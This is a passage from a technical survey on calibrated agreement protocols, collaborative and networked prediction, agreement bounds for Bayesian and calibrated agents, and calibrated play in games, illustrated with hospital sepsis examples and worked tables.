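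The weak learning condition is harder to satisfy for policies than for predictions. Suppose the risk of sepsis is 0.9 and each of two reassuring signs lowers it by 0.25. Alice sees one sign and Bob the other, and all four combinations are equally common. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so treating is better when the risk is above 0.5. Patients with Alice's sign have an average risk of 0.525, so she would still treat them, and Bob would do the same for patients with his sign. Neither agent therefore has a policy that beats treating everyone. A joint policy does, because patients with both signs have a risk of only 0.4. Leaving them untreated gains 0.2 for a quarter of the patients, or 0.05 on average. The condition fails here although the risk is a sum of two contributions, a case where it holds for linear predictors and squared error. If the agents exchanged predictions instead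 of actions, Alice would report 0.525 for a patient with both signs, and Bob could work out that the risk is 0.4.

### Why swap regret on actions does not give agreement

For numerical predictions, having no swap regret to a class that includes the constants implied calibration, and calibration led to agreement. For actions, having no swap regret doesn't imply calibration. Suppose half of all patients develop sepsis, and neither agent has any useful information. In every round Alice predicts 0.9 and says "treat", while Bob predicts 0.1 and says "don't treat". Both actions have an average utility of 0.5, so neither agent has any swap regret. But given her prediction, Alice expects to lose 0.8 in utility if she accepts Bob's action, and Bob expects to lose as much if he accepts hers, so they never agree.

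Bias in a numerical prediction always increases squared error. Utility depends only on the chosen action, so bias lowers it only by leading to a worse action. Decision calibration rules out this example, because Alice's predictions average 0.9 on days when the average outcome is 0.5. This is why Collina and colleagues require each agent both to be decision-conversation calibrated and to have low swap regret given the partner's last action. Cross-calibration guarantees both when the class includes the constant policies.

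Joint accuracy doesn't depend on agreement. The direct comparison from the previous section also works if we replace the drop in squared error with the gain in utility, which can total at most 1 per day. With 101 rounds and no other errors, this comparison guarantees that some round has an average swap regret of at most 0.01. The published argument, which relies on agreement, guarantees only 0.2.

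## Data from a fixed distribution and single conversations between Bayesians

The online guarantees need so many days partly because they hold even when an opponent chooses the cases. Two stronger assumptions make the problem easier. In the batch setting, one fixed but unknown distribution generates every case, so Alice and Bob can train on past cases and apply what they learn to new ones. In Aumann's setting, they also know the distribution, which is their common prior, and the theory can also cover a single conversation.

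### Training on past cases

Suppose a hospital has records of n past patients. Alice has her bedside notes on each patient, Bob has the laboratory data, and both know the outcomes. In *Collaborative Prediction*, by Collina and colleagues, the two agents discuss all n patients at once in one long exchange. In each round, one agent sends a prediction for every patient, rounded to a multiple of 1/m, and Bob goes first.

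1. Bob fits a regression of the outcomes on his laboratory data and sends its predictions.
2. Alice groups the patients by Bob's prediction. Within each group she runs the boosting method of Globus-Harris and colleagues on her own features, until another pass lowers the group's average squared error by less than 1/m².
3. If her result beats Bob's number by more than 1/m² on a group, she adopts it for that group. Otherwise she keeps his number.
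4. She stores the rule she chose for each group and sends her predictions. Bob then does the same with the groups that her predictions define.
5. Training ends after a round that changes no prediction.

Here is the whole procedure on eight patients, with m = 20. Alice checks each patient for a sign of infection, and Bob's records show whether the patient takes a drug that makes this sign unreliable.

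| Patients | Sign (Alice sees) | Drug (Bob sees) | Sepsis cases | Round 1 (Bob) | Round 2 (Alice) | Round 3 (Bob) | Round 4 (Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | absent | no | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | absent | yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | present | no | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | present | yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average squared error | | | | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

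Half of the patients on the drug and half of those off it developed sepsis, so Bob's first regression predicts 0.5 for everyone. Alice therefore has a single group of eight, which her sign splits into groups at 0.25 and 0.75. Bob now has two groups, and the drug matters in both. In the group at 0.25, for example, one of the two patients on the drug developed sepsis, but neither of the two off it did.

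In round 4, Alice looks at the four patients for whom Bob predicted 0.5. One of the two with the sign fell ill, and so did one of the two without it, so she cannot improve on 0.5. She accepts all of Bob's predictions and training ends. The best linear predictor that uses both features ignores the drug and has an error of 0.1875, which is higher than the agents' error.

### Predicting a new case

For a new patient, Alice and Bob replay the exchange with the rules they stored. Suppose the patient has the sign and takes the drug. Bob predicts 0.5. Alice's round-2 rule for patients at 0.5 gives 0.75 when the sign is present, so she predicts 0.75. Bob's rule for patients at 0.75 gives 0.5 when they take the drug, and Alice accepts 0.5.

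Neither agent could reach this answer alone, because each rule depends on the number the other agent just sent. The agents don't need to learn the outcome afterwards, since training is over. They agree exactly on every new patient, because the rule stored for the last round is to accept the partner's number. The online agreement theorem guarantees only ε-agreement, and only on most days.

### Rounds, accuracy and sample size

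Collina and colleagues state that training ends within m² rounds. If the weak learning condition holds with margin w, the final model's average squared error on the training cases exceeds that of the best joint predictor by at most

2w⁻¹(3/m).

The reason is simpler than in the online setting, where the agents had to talk past their agreement. When training ends, the last speaker has just found no group that their own features would improve by much. The other agent had already done the same kind of fitting one round earlier. The shared predictions therefore have little swap regret to either agent's class, and the boosting theorem applies directly. (If Alice accepts Bob's opening regression outright, he has not yet looked for improvements within his own groups, so he should take one more turn before they stop.)

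For bounded linear predictors with C = 1, the bound is 8√(3/m). Getting within 0.1 of the best joint predictor takes m = 19,200 and up to 369 million rounds.

Both halves of the published result treat small groups incorrectly. The accuracy proof adds up the regret of all m groups, although each group contains only a share of the patients. Averaging instead gives a regret of order 1/m², so m of about 250 is enough. The proof of the limit on rounds does not account for the fact that an improvement of 1/m² on a group with 1% of the patients lowers the overall error by only 0.01/m², so training could last longer than m² rounds. The limit does hold if the agents stop as soon as a round lowers the overall average error by less than 1/m² and keep the predictions from before that round. They lose little accuracy by doing this.

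A model that fits past patients may still do badly on new ones, and this one consists of many regressions on ever smaller groups. To limit the risk of overfitting, Collina and colleagues count the parts of the final model. They rewrite it as a rule that combines yes-or-no predictors. There are at most m² rounds with up to m² passes in each, and each pass adds at most about m³ predictors, which makes m⁷ in all. The average error on the training cases is then within ε of the expected error on new cases, with probability 1 − α, if n is at least of order

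(m⁷ d log(md) + log(1/α)) / ε².

Here d measures the flexibility of the joint class, and for linear predictors it is roughly the number of features.

With m = 19,200, the factor m⁷ alone is about 10³⁰, and with m = 250 it is about 6 × 10¹⁶. Both figures are far below the 10⁵⁶ days of the published online bound, but they are still too large to be useful to a hospital. Because the distribution is fixed, Alice and Bob can instead set some patients aside and test the finished model on them. About 5,000 such patients are enough to estimate the model's average squared error to within 0.02, with 95% confidence. Each agent can also use these patients to check whether their own features would still improve predictions for any group. They can't directly measure the gap between the model and the best joint predictor, because that would require pooling their features.

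The batch algorithm also takes less computation. It needs only ordinary regression, whereas an online agent draws its predictions at random from many copies of a learning algorithm. But the batch guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes. If a new strain of infection arrives, Alice and Bob will keep using the rules they learned from the old one, while online agents would adjust as outcomes came in.

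### Comparison with vertically federated learning

In vertically federated learning, several parties also hold different features of the same cases, and they want to train one joint model without any party revealing its data. Collina and colleagues describe the standard approach as gradient descent on all the features, with encryption protecting the data. For example, Hardy and colleagues (2017) train a logistic regression with additively homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Cheng and colleagues (2021) use a similar method to train models based on decision trees.

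Alice and Bob exchange only predictions, so they need no encryption and no common model. With m = 100, a prediction takes 7 bits, so a training round for 100,000 patients takes about 88 kilobytes, whether Bob has ten laboratory values or a CT scan for each patient. 10,000 rounds would take less than a gigabyte. Each agent can use whatever learning method suits their data, which helps when one has tools for images and the other for text.

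A joint model, however, can learn any pattern it can express, including one where sepsis depends on exactly one of two signs being present. Alice and Bob would stay at 0.5 on such patients, because the weak learning condition fails. Exchanging predictions also doesn't keep the features secret. In the table above, Alice's numbers in round 2 show exactly which patients had the sign. The protocol is therefore better suited to parties who cannot combine their features than to parties who have to hide them.

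It also suits two computer systems better than a doctor and a model, because a human Alice would have to produce new predictions for all n patients in every training round. Collina and colleagues suggest data of several types, such as images and text, as a good first test, and expect realistic tests with people to be harder.

### From imagined days to one real conversation

Aumann's theorem and its successors concern a single case, while the theorems about calibrated agents concern averages over many days and so don't seem to apply to one conversation. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues use a thought experiment to connect the two.

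Suppose Alice and Bob are Bayesians with a common and correct prior, and they are about to discuss one patient. Imagine that they go on to discuss more patients, T in total, all drawn independently from the prior. The argument has two steps.

First, Bayesians satisfy the calibration conditions over these imagined days. If someone redrew the outcome from Alice's posterior at the moment she announces her posterior expectation, the probability of any record of the conversation and its outcome would stay the same, because her posterior is by definition the distribution of the outcome given what she knows. We can therefore treat her as stating the true mean of a random draw just before it happens. However Bob behaves, her errors on any group of days that she could identify in advance then cancel, apart from a total of order √T due to chance.

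Exact posteriors may never repeat, so Collina and colleagues sort them into buckets and measure error by the distance to calibration. They show that over T days this distance is at most of order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor, so the error per day tends to zero as T grows.

Second, all the imagined conversations have the same distribution. A Bayesian learns nothing about the next patient from earlier ones, because the prior is already known and the cases are independent. Each conversation therefore depends only on that day's patient and is equally likely to be long on any day. If the expected share of long conversations is at most δ, the first one is long with probability at most δ.

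Only the first conversation has to take place, and the rest are imagined. This removes the main practical weakness of the online theorems, whose error terms become small only after trillions of days. We can imagine any number of days, so we can let T go to infinity and drop those terms.

### Bounds on the length of the conversation

Collina and colleagues use this reduction to turn each of their agreement theorems into one about a single conversation. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the patient, two Bayesians reach ε-agreement within the following numbers of rounds:

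| What they announce | Bound on rounds | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 3/(ε²δ) | 3,000 |
| d numbers | 3d/(ε²δ) | 30,000 for d = 10 |
| Best action | 3/(2εδ) + 1 | 151 |

The first row recovers Aaronson's bound for Bayesians, up to a constant. The bounds in the other two rows are new. As before, the bound for actions doesn't depend on the number of possible diagnoses, and its ε measures a loss of utility.

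The factor of 3 comes from dividing the failure probability δ equally among three events, namely that Alice is poorly calibrated, that Bob is, and that the conversation is one of the long ones. We can avoid it, because over enough imagined days the first two events become as unlikely as we want. The bound for d numbers then falls to about d/(ε²δ). For actions, the direct argument from the previous section gives 1 + 1/(εδ), or 101 rounds in the example. (The published bound for actions relies on a theorem that is too strong by a factor of 2, but the unnecessary factor of 3 more than makes up for this, so the bound is still correct.)

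### How accurate agreeing Bayesians are

Aaronson deliberately asked only how soon the agents agree, not whether their predictions are accurate. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues use the same thought experiment to show that Bayesians who talk for long enough are also accurate, whatever their common prior.

A Bayesian's posterior expectation has the lowest expected squared error of any prediction based on what that person knows. Alice knows her own features and everything Bob has said, so no predictor in her class can be expected to do better, even if she may choose a different one for each pair of successive predictions. Her expected conversation swap regret is therefore zero, and so is Bob's. For the imagined days, the proof must also rule out that some predictor does better by luck. This requires that the classes not be too flexible, and bounded linear predictors meet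 this condition. The online theorem then implies that after K rounds, the expected excess error over the best joint predictor is at most of order w⁻¹(K^(−1/3)). For bounded linear predictors, this is of order C × K^(−1/6). If we ignore constants and set C = 1, the bound falls to 0.1 after a million rounds.

Collina and colleagues know of no earlier result of this kind that holds for every prior. Frongillo and colleagues had shown that agreement leads to the pooled posterior, a stronger benchmark, but only for priors that satisfy their substitutes condition.

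For joint predictors that add a function of Alice's features to a function of Bob's, there is also a short direct proof. Suppose both agents now have the same posterior expectation p, and let e = y − p be the part of the outcome that it misses. Since p is Alice's posterior expectation, e averages to zero given anything she knows, so E[e f_A] = 0 for every function f_A of her features. Since p is also Bob's, E[e f_B] = 0 for every function of his. Any joint predictor h = f_A + f_B + b, where b is a constant, therefore satisfies

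E[(h − y)²] = E[(h − p)²] + E[e²].

The last term is the agents' own expected squared error, so h cannot beat them.

If they only nearly agree, with posteriors p for Alice and q for Bob, E[e f_B] is no longer zero. But it is at most C × E|p − q| when f_B lies between −C and C, and the excess error of Alice's prediction is then at most

2C × E|p − q|.

The same bound holds for Bob. If their posteriors differ by 0.05 on average and C = 1, each is within 0.1 of the best joint predictor.

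This also improves the bound on the number of rounds. As in the online setting, at least one of the K − 1 replies has a mean squared change of at most 1/(4(K − 1)), and so a mean absolute change of at most 1/(2√(K − 1)). Since later replies cannot raise the expected error, the excess error after K rounds is at most C/√(K − 1). With C = 1, the excess is at most 0.1 after 101 rounds.

Here the agents must compare their current posteriors, not the last numbers they announced. In the earlier protein example, both agents sometimes announce 0.5, but Alice's posterior becomes 0 or 1 as soon as she hears Bob's answer.

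### Why two-sign patients are no counterexample

When sepsis strikes exactly the patients with one of two signs, Alice and Bob predict 0.5 for everyone, but so does the best joint linear predictor, so this doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem. If a and b are 1 when a sign is present and 0 when it is absent, the outcome is

y = a + b − 2ab.

No sum of a function of a and a function of b can reproduce the product ab.

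Bayesians can still learn from such interactions when their prior makes one agent's information useful by itself. The table with the sign and the drug also contains an interaction, because the sign predicts sepsis only in patients who don't take the drug. Two Bayesians whose prior matched those eight patients would make the same predictions as in the table and reach an error of 0.125, while the best sum of a function of the sign and a function of the drug has an error of 0.1875. They succeed because Alice's sign is informative by itself, and once she has announced 0.25 or 0.75, Bob's information about the drug becomes useful too. With the two-sign patients, neither agent ever has a reason to move away from 0.5.

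## More than two agents and networks of agents

Suppose a nurse and a radiologist join Alice and Bob, and each knows something about the patient that the others don't. The two-agent agreement theorem extends to such a group. In many organisations, though, each department passes its prediction to the next and gets no reply. The last department can still predict well, but only if the chain is long enough.

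### One conversation with n agents

Collina and colleagues let n agents speak in a fixed order, with everyone hearing every prediction. One agent must meet more conditions than the others, and here it is Bob, because an engineer can program him to meet them. He must be conversation calibrated with respect to each of the other agents separately. On the days when Alice's most recent prediction was v and Bob predicts p, the average outcome must be p, and the same must hold for the nurse's and the radiologist's most recent predictions. The others only have to be calibrated given Bob's most recent prediction. The conversation ends when everyone is within ε/2 of Bob, which puts any two agents within ε of each other.

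The proof tracks Bob's squared error from one of his turns to the next. Suppose he says p and the nurse answers q. As with two agents, her total squared error is lower than his by the sum of (p − q)². Bob's next prediction is calibrated given q, so it is at least as accurate as hers. The same holds for every other colleague. Whenever a conversation continues after everyone has spoken, at least one of the n − 1 colleagues is ε/2 or more away from Bob. So some single colleague is that far away on at least 1/(n − 1) of these days, and Bob's total error falls by at least ε²/(4(n − 1)) times the number of conversations that continue.

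Collina and colleagues state that on at least a 1 − δ share of days, the agents agree within

2n/(ε²δ) rounds,

given enough days. For five agents and ε = δ = 0.1, this is 10,000 rounds, or 2,000 turns each. (The published proof counts the reduction in error once per round, although it occurs only once every n rounds. If Bob's opening predictions are calibrated, so that his average error starts at 0.25 or less, the argument supports about n(n − 1)/(ε²δ) rounds. That is within the stated bound for up to three agents, but it is 20,000 rounds for five.)

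Bob could instead try to be calibrated given all his colleagues' latest predictions at once. With ten colleagues and ten buckets per prediction, he would have to divide the days into ten billion groups, nearly all of which would be empty. If he takes the colleagues one at a time, he needs only 100 groups, ten for each colleague. The number of groups then grows linearly with the number of colleagues instead of exponentially.

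Each day belongs to one group for every colleague, so these groups overlap. Bob can't run a separate copy of Almost-One-Step-Ahead for each group, because Alice's copy and the nurse's copy might produce different forecasts for the same day. He instead uses the algorithm of Noarov and colleagues, which can handle overlapping groups. He may still be wrong on days with particular combinations of his colleagues' predictions, as long as the errors cancel within each group.

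### Learning once, in a fixed order

*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies agents in a directed network without loops, where an agent cannot reply to those whose predictions it receives. Each agent sees some features of every case, along with the predictions of its direct predecessors, and fits a single linear regression to these inputs. It then passes its predictions on and never revises them. As in the batch setting, one fixed distribution generates the cases. The benchmark is the best linear predictor that uses every feature, and an agent's excess error is its average squared error minus the benchmark's.

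Even when the agents on a path see all the features between them, their final prediction can be inaccurate if they act in the wrong order. In the earlier protein example, Alice sees the normal level and Bob sees the current one. If Alice goes first, she passes on 0.5 for every patient, and Bob does no better than he would alone. If Bob goes first, he passes on half the current level, and Alice doubles his number, subtracts the normal level and is always right.

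In a conversation, the order would hardly matter, because Alice could speak again after hearing Bob. In a network, her features are used again only if a later agent on the path also has them. An agent in a network gives its predecessor's prediction the same regression coefficient for all patients, whereas an agent in a conversation learns a separate rule for each range of its partner's predictions. Linear agents in a network therefore can't beat the best linear predictor, although agents in a conversation sometimes do. Agents in a network also don't have to agree, and the early agents on a path keep their poor predictions even if the last agent's are excellent.

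### Why long paths work

Consider a path of L agents in which any s consecutive agents see all the features between them. If 20 agents take turns seeing one of five features, then L = 20 and s = 5. Kearns and colleagues prove that the last agent's excess error is at most of order

s/√L,

provided that the features and the benchmark's coefficients are bounded.

1. The errors left by a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with each of its inputs. One input is the predecessor's prediction, so the average squared error falls at each step by exactly the average squared change in the prediction.
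2. The error can only fall by a limited amount in total. If we cut the path into L/s blocks of s agents, the error falls by at most about s/L in at least one block.
3. Predictions hardly change within that block. Each agent's errors are uncorrelated with its own features, so the errors of the block's last agent are nearly uncorrelated with all the features.
4. A linear predictor with that property is nearly as good as the best one. If the error falls by u over the block, the excess at its end is at most of order √(su), which is s/√L when u is s/L. Later agents never increase the error.

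The argument uses squared error in much the same way as the proofs about conversations, but without calibration or buckets. It also extends beyond linear regression. An agent with a class of decision trees or neural networks can repeatedly look for the model most correlated with its remaining errors, add that model's output as a new feature, and refit the regression. The bound is still of order s/√L, but relative to the best linear combination of models from the agents' classes.

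### An example that needs many passes

Kearns and colleagues also construct features whose usefulness becomes apparent very slowly. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the outcome is z₃, perhaps a score for how severe an illness will become. Three laboratories each measure one of the quantities z₁, z₂ − z₁ and z₃ − z₂. The three results sum to z₃, but the first two are uncorrelated with it.

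The table shows the average squared error along a path where agents see the three results in this order, over and over. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1.

| Pass | After the agent who sees z₁ | After the agent who sees z₂ − z₁ | After the agent who sees z₃ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 0.0028 |

In the first pass, only the third agent can predict anything, and it passes on half of its result. The unwanted part of that prediction is z₂, so the second laboratory's result becomes useful in the second pass. Using that result adds z₁ as new noise, so the first laboratory's result becomes useful in the third pass.

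With k features of this kind, the useful information spreads back by one feature per pass. Kearns and colleagues show that after p < k passes, the error is at least 1/(p + 1). In terms of the path, this is an excess error of order s/L, compared with their upper bound of s/√L.

### Hub and spokes

Having many agents does not make up for the lack of a long path. Suppose the same three laboratories all send their predictions directly to Alice, who has no measurements of her own. This is a hub-and-spokes network, with Alice as the hub.

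The first two laboratories each make a measurement that does not predict the outcome by itself, so they send 0 for every patient. The third sends half of its result, and Alice's best prediction is to repeat that number, which gives an error of 0.5. Together, the three measurements would allow a perfect prediction, but the numbers Alice receives contain no information about the first two. Another thousand laboratories making the same three measurements would not improve her prediction, because they would send the same numbers.

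If Alice measures z₂ − z₁ herself, her error falls to 1/3. When each agent sees one feature, this is the lowest error possible in any network of depth 2, where depth is the number of agents on the longest path. More generally, Kearns and colleagues prove that for D + 1 features built in this way, no agent in any network of depth D can have an error below 1/(D + 1).

This is because useful information spreads slowly. After D steps, a prediction can depend only on the last D features, each of which is the difference between two neighbouring quantities. The best combination of these features is the outcome minus the average of all D + 1 quantities, so the prediction's error is that average, which has a variance of 1/(D + 1).

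That is a worst case. In experiments on two real datasets, Kearns and colleagues found that predictions converged quickly to those of the best joint model as depth increased. Agents that received input from more agents also often predicted better, which the worst-case theory does not explain.

### The best rate along a path

Two papers from 2026 address the gap between s/L and s/√L. In August, in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Networked Information Aggregation*, Pal (2026) proved that the error in the repeating example is at least 1/(36√p) after p passes. The older bound of 1/(p + 1) is stronger until p reaches almost 1,300, but Pal also gives a sharper version of the new bound. For 101 features and 100 passes, a path of 10,100 agents, the sharper version guarantees an error of at least 0.024, whereas the older bound gives 0.0099. Pal also proves a lower bound of order 1/√p for other convex losses,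 including the logistic loss.

Pal presents this as settling how the error depends on depth when the number of features is fixed. But the bound only covers paths with fewer passes than features, and in September Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*, found the worst-case rate for all depths. The excess error can stay above a fixed constant until the path has about s² agents. Beyond that, the best possible guarantee is of order

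s²/L.

For long paths, this is much better than s/√L. The earlier proof bounded the error's total fall along the path by its starting amount. Bateni and colleagues apply the argument only to the second half, where the error can fall by no more than the excess remaining at the midpoint. Because this limit is smaller, some block changes even less, which gives a smaller excess at the end. Induction on the length of the path completes the proof.

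Their step also improves the earlier bound for conversations. Suppose Alice and Bob meet their swap-regret conditions exactly and use bounded linear predictors with C = 1. If the excess error is e, the boosting theorem implies that the next reply lowers it by at least e²/64. If the excess starts at 0.25, it is at most 0.1 after 385 rounds, instead of about 1,600.

To show that s²/L cannot be improved, Bateni and colleagues construct features that all contain the same large source of noise. Each feature's informative part is small and differs only slightly from the previous feature's. An agent's errors are already uncorrelated with the previous feature, so adding a nearly identical feature reduces them very little. The guaranteed excess at a length of s² is about 1/12,600, but it does not shrink as s grows.

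This construction has to change with the length of the path. Bateni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed distribution and fixed s, every s further agents multiply the excess by at most some q below 1. The last rows of the table show how fast the excess can shrink. But q can be extremely close to 1, so we can't use it to estimate the required length without knowing the distribution.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

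For binary outcomes, such as whether a patient has sepsis, agents can use logistic regression and pass on logits instead of probabilities. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.2 for p = 0.9. Logistic regression adds up its inputs on this scale, so a later agent can combine logits linearly. The measure of error is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome.

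*Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, May 2026) proves an upper bound of order s/√L for this setting and a lower bound of order k/L for k features. The exact relation between falls in error and changes in prediction no longer holds, so the proof instead uses the fact that a fall in cross-entropy is at least twice the average squared change in the probabilities. This inequality is enough for the same argument about blocks.

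The September paper on rates closes this gap too, with the same order s²/L. To prove the lower bound, it shows that when the features are normally distributed and the true logit is a linear function of them, each agent's logit is a number between 0 and 1 times the least-squares prediction of the true logit. The slow examples for regression are therefore also slow for classification.

### Designing a network for exact aggregation

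The work discussed so far takes the network as given. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) lets a designer choose which one of d features each agent sees and which other agents it hears from. The last agent must match the best linear predictor exactly.

If every agent hears from only one other and there are three or more features, no finite depth removes the excess error for every distribution. A designer who knows the distribution can limit this error but cannot always remove it. With features and coefficients scaled to be at most 1, the lowest worst-case excess the designer can achieve at depth L is between 1/(640L) and 1/(L + 1).

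A second incoming prediction changes this, as the three laboratories show. The agent who sees z₃ − z₂ goes first and sends half of it, which we can call f₁. The agent who sees z₂ − z₁ then combines it with f₁ and sends f₂ = (2z₃ − z₂ − z₁)/3. If the agent who sees z₁ hears only f₂, its error is 0.2. If it hears f₁ as well, it can compute

z₁ + 3f₂ − 2f₁ = z₃

and is always right. The two predictions mix the same measurements in different proportions, so a third agent can separate them.

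Bateni and colleagues prove that this works in general:

| Predictions each agent may receive | Depth needed if the designer knows the distribution | Depth needed if not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no finite depth is enough | no finite depth is enough |
| 2 | order d | order d log d |
| 3 or more (fixed limit) | d | order d log d |

If the limit on how many predictions each agent may receive is two or more, the number of agents needed is of order d² in the worst case, whether or not the designer knows the distribution. For ten features, that is on the order of 100 agents, but the constant factor is very large when the limit is two. The result assumes that agents fit their regressions to the true distribution and pass on their predictions without rounding. In the example above, multiplying f₂ by 3 also multiplies any error in it by 3.

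### Agreement on many quantities without a common prior

The networks above need data on many cases. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) instead studies how much N agents who need not share a prior must communicate to agree about M quantities in a single case. The agents are meant to be people and AI systems who have to agree on how helpful, harmless or honest an AI system's behaviour is.

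Each quantity has up to D possible states of the world. Every agent has its own prior over these states and private information that rules some of them out. The agents announce expectations and update by Bayes' rule. They succeed if, for every quantity and every pair of agents, the pair's expectations differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

Nayebi proves that this takes at most of order

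MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

The first term is the number of messages needed to reach a common prior. As long as the agents disagree, some agent can rule out more states after every N or so messages. With N agents and D states, this can happen only about ND times, so after about N²D messages per quantity, some single prior is consistent with everyone's beliefs. The agents adopt it and continue with Aaronson's method, which accounts for the second term. If there are 20 relevant yes-or-no facts, D is about a million, and five agents need on the order of 26 million messages for the first stage alone.

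The lower bounds are on the number of bits the agents must exchange for the worst choice of quantities and priors. They depend on the prior distance ν, which measures how far the agents' priors are from any common prior.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed, at least of order |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Protocols that keep the agents' final beliefs close relative to ν | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
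| Protocols that build a common prior and in which each bit shifts the evidence by a limited factor | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The factor N² may be too large, because the proof of the general bound adds up a two-agent bound over all pairs, even though one message can help many pairs at once. In the proof's example, the agents could pass on a running total of what they have seen and then share the result, which takes only about N log(N/ε) bits. The dependence on M is better supported, since M unrelated quantities require M separate answers. Nayebi concludes that people should try to align AI systems with a short list of values instead of all human values.

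### What the lower bounds mean for calibrated agents

Calibrated agents can agree without meeting these bounds because they don't have to use what they know. Suppose the outcome is the average of two numbers, one seen by Alice and the other by Bob. Bayesians have to exchange about log(1/ε) bits before their expectations are within ε of each other, whereas calibrated agents can both announce the long-run average outcome and agree in round 2.

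For agents who do use their information, the general bound is still small. With two agents, one quantity and ε = 0.1, log(1/ε) is about 3.3 bits, roughly the length of one prediction rounded to the nearest tenth. The bound allows agreement within 1,000 rounds but doesn't show that agents need that many. The terms with ν don't apply to agents assumed only to be calibrated, because these agents need no prior over states.

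Nayebi compares several frameworks and says the calibration approach handles approximate agreement, many agents and limited computing power without a common prior. He says it doesn't cover noisy messages, differences in the resources people and machines need, or multiple quantities, and that it lacks lower bounds. Excluding multiple quantities is too strict, because Collina and colleagues' theorem for d components covers agreement on several quantities at once. The resources needed also grow with the number of quantities, as we would expect from Nayebi's bound.

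When Nayebi's agents have limited computing power, they estimate one another's expectations by sampling, and the proven bound on their running time is exponential in D. One reason is that if two priors differ only in a state with probability ν, the agents may need about 1/ν samples to find the difference. Calibrated agents don't sample from priors, but they also struggle with rare cases. An infection that affects one patient in a million will typically be absent from their record for hundreds of thousands of days.

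Agents in Nayebi's bound never have to learn an outcome, but the number of messages grows with D, which doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact. Calibrated agents can agree in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on D, but they need a long record of outcomes. A hospital can build that record for sepsis because it can find out which patients developed it. When people and AI systems discuss how honest an answer was, there may be no later event that reveals the correct value, in which case their calibration can't be measured.

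## Agents with different goals

The agreement theorems assume that Alice and Bob report their true predictions. If Bob's maker profits whenever Alice prescribes a certain drug, Bob may do better by reporting a different one. Game theorists used calibration to study self-interested players long before anyone applied it to conversations.

### Calibrated players in a repeated game

Suppose Alice and Bob each run a hospital ward, and the two wards have one scanner between them. Every day, each ward either shares the time slots or rushes all its patients to the scanner at once. The table gives Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

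| | Bob shares | Bob rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shares | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Alice rushes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Imagine an umpire who draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. If D(x, y) is the probability that the umpire picks x for Alice and y for Bob, her half of the condition is

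Σ D(x, y) [u(x, y) − u(x′, y)] ≥ 0, for every x and x′,

where u is her payoff and the sum runs over Bob's actions y.

Suppose the umpire never tells both players to rush and picks each of the other three pairs of instructions with probability 1/3. When Alice hears "share", Bob is equally likely to have heard "share" or "rush", so sharing is worth 4 to her on average and rushing is worth 3.5. When she hears "rush", Bob must have heard "share", so rushing is worth 7 and sharing is worth 6. She obeys in both cases, and by symmetry so does Bob.

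The wards can reach such a pattern without an umpire. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that if each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and plays a best response to each forecast, the frequencies of the action pairs approach the set of correlated equilibria. Here is a three-day cycle that fits the theorem:

| Day | Alice | Bob | Alice's forecast that Bob shares | Bob's forecast that Alice shares |
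|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shares | shares | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | shares | rushes | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | rushes | shares | 1 | 1/2 |

Alice could do better by noticing the cycle and rushing on day 1, but calibration doesn't require her to notice it.

The proof averages Alice's forecasts. Sharing is a best response for her exactly when she gives Bob at most a 2/3 chance of sharing, so on the days she shares, all her forecasts are at most 2/3. Because her forecasts are calibrated, Bob's actual frequency of sharing on those days equals their average, which is also at most 2/3. Sharing was therefore a best response to that frequency, as the definition of a correlated equilibrium requires. The same argument works for any action in any finite game, because the forecasts that make an action a best response form a convex set.

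Players must also break ties between equally good moves by a fixed rule. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both could forecast a 50% chance of heads every day, but play heads on even days and tails on odd days. Their forecasts would be calibrated, but the coins would match every time, and the loser could gain by playing the opposite side.

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the umpire's two draws are independent. Foster and Vohra showed that in almost every game, calibrated players can end up at any correlated equilibrium, so calibration alone does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

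This theorem is about the players' behaviour. Alice predicts Bob's action and Bob predicts hers, so they have no shared outside event to agree on. The frequencies may also keep moving within the set of equilibria. Aumann had derived correlated equilibrium from rationality and a common prior. Here calibration replaces the common prior, and each player can achieve calibration alone, whatever the other does.

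### A principal and an agent without a common prior

In a principal-agent problem in economics, a principal commits to a policy and an agent responds to it. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) uses the example of a drug company, Bob, that designs clinical trials for a regulator, Alice. Bob gains whenever Alice approves a drug, while Alice gains when she approves a good drug or rejects a poor one.

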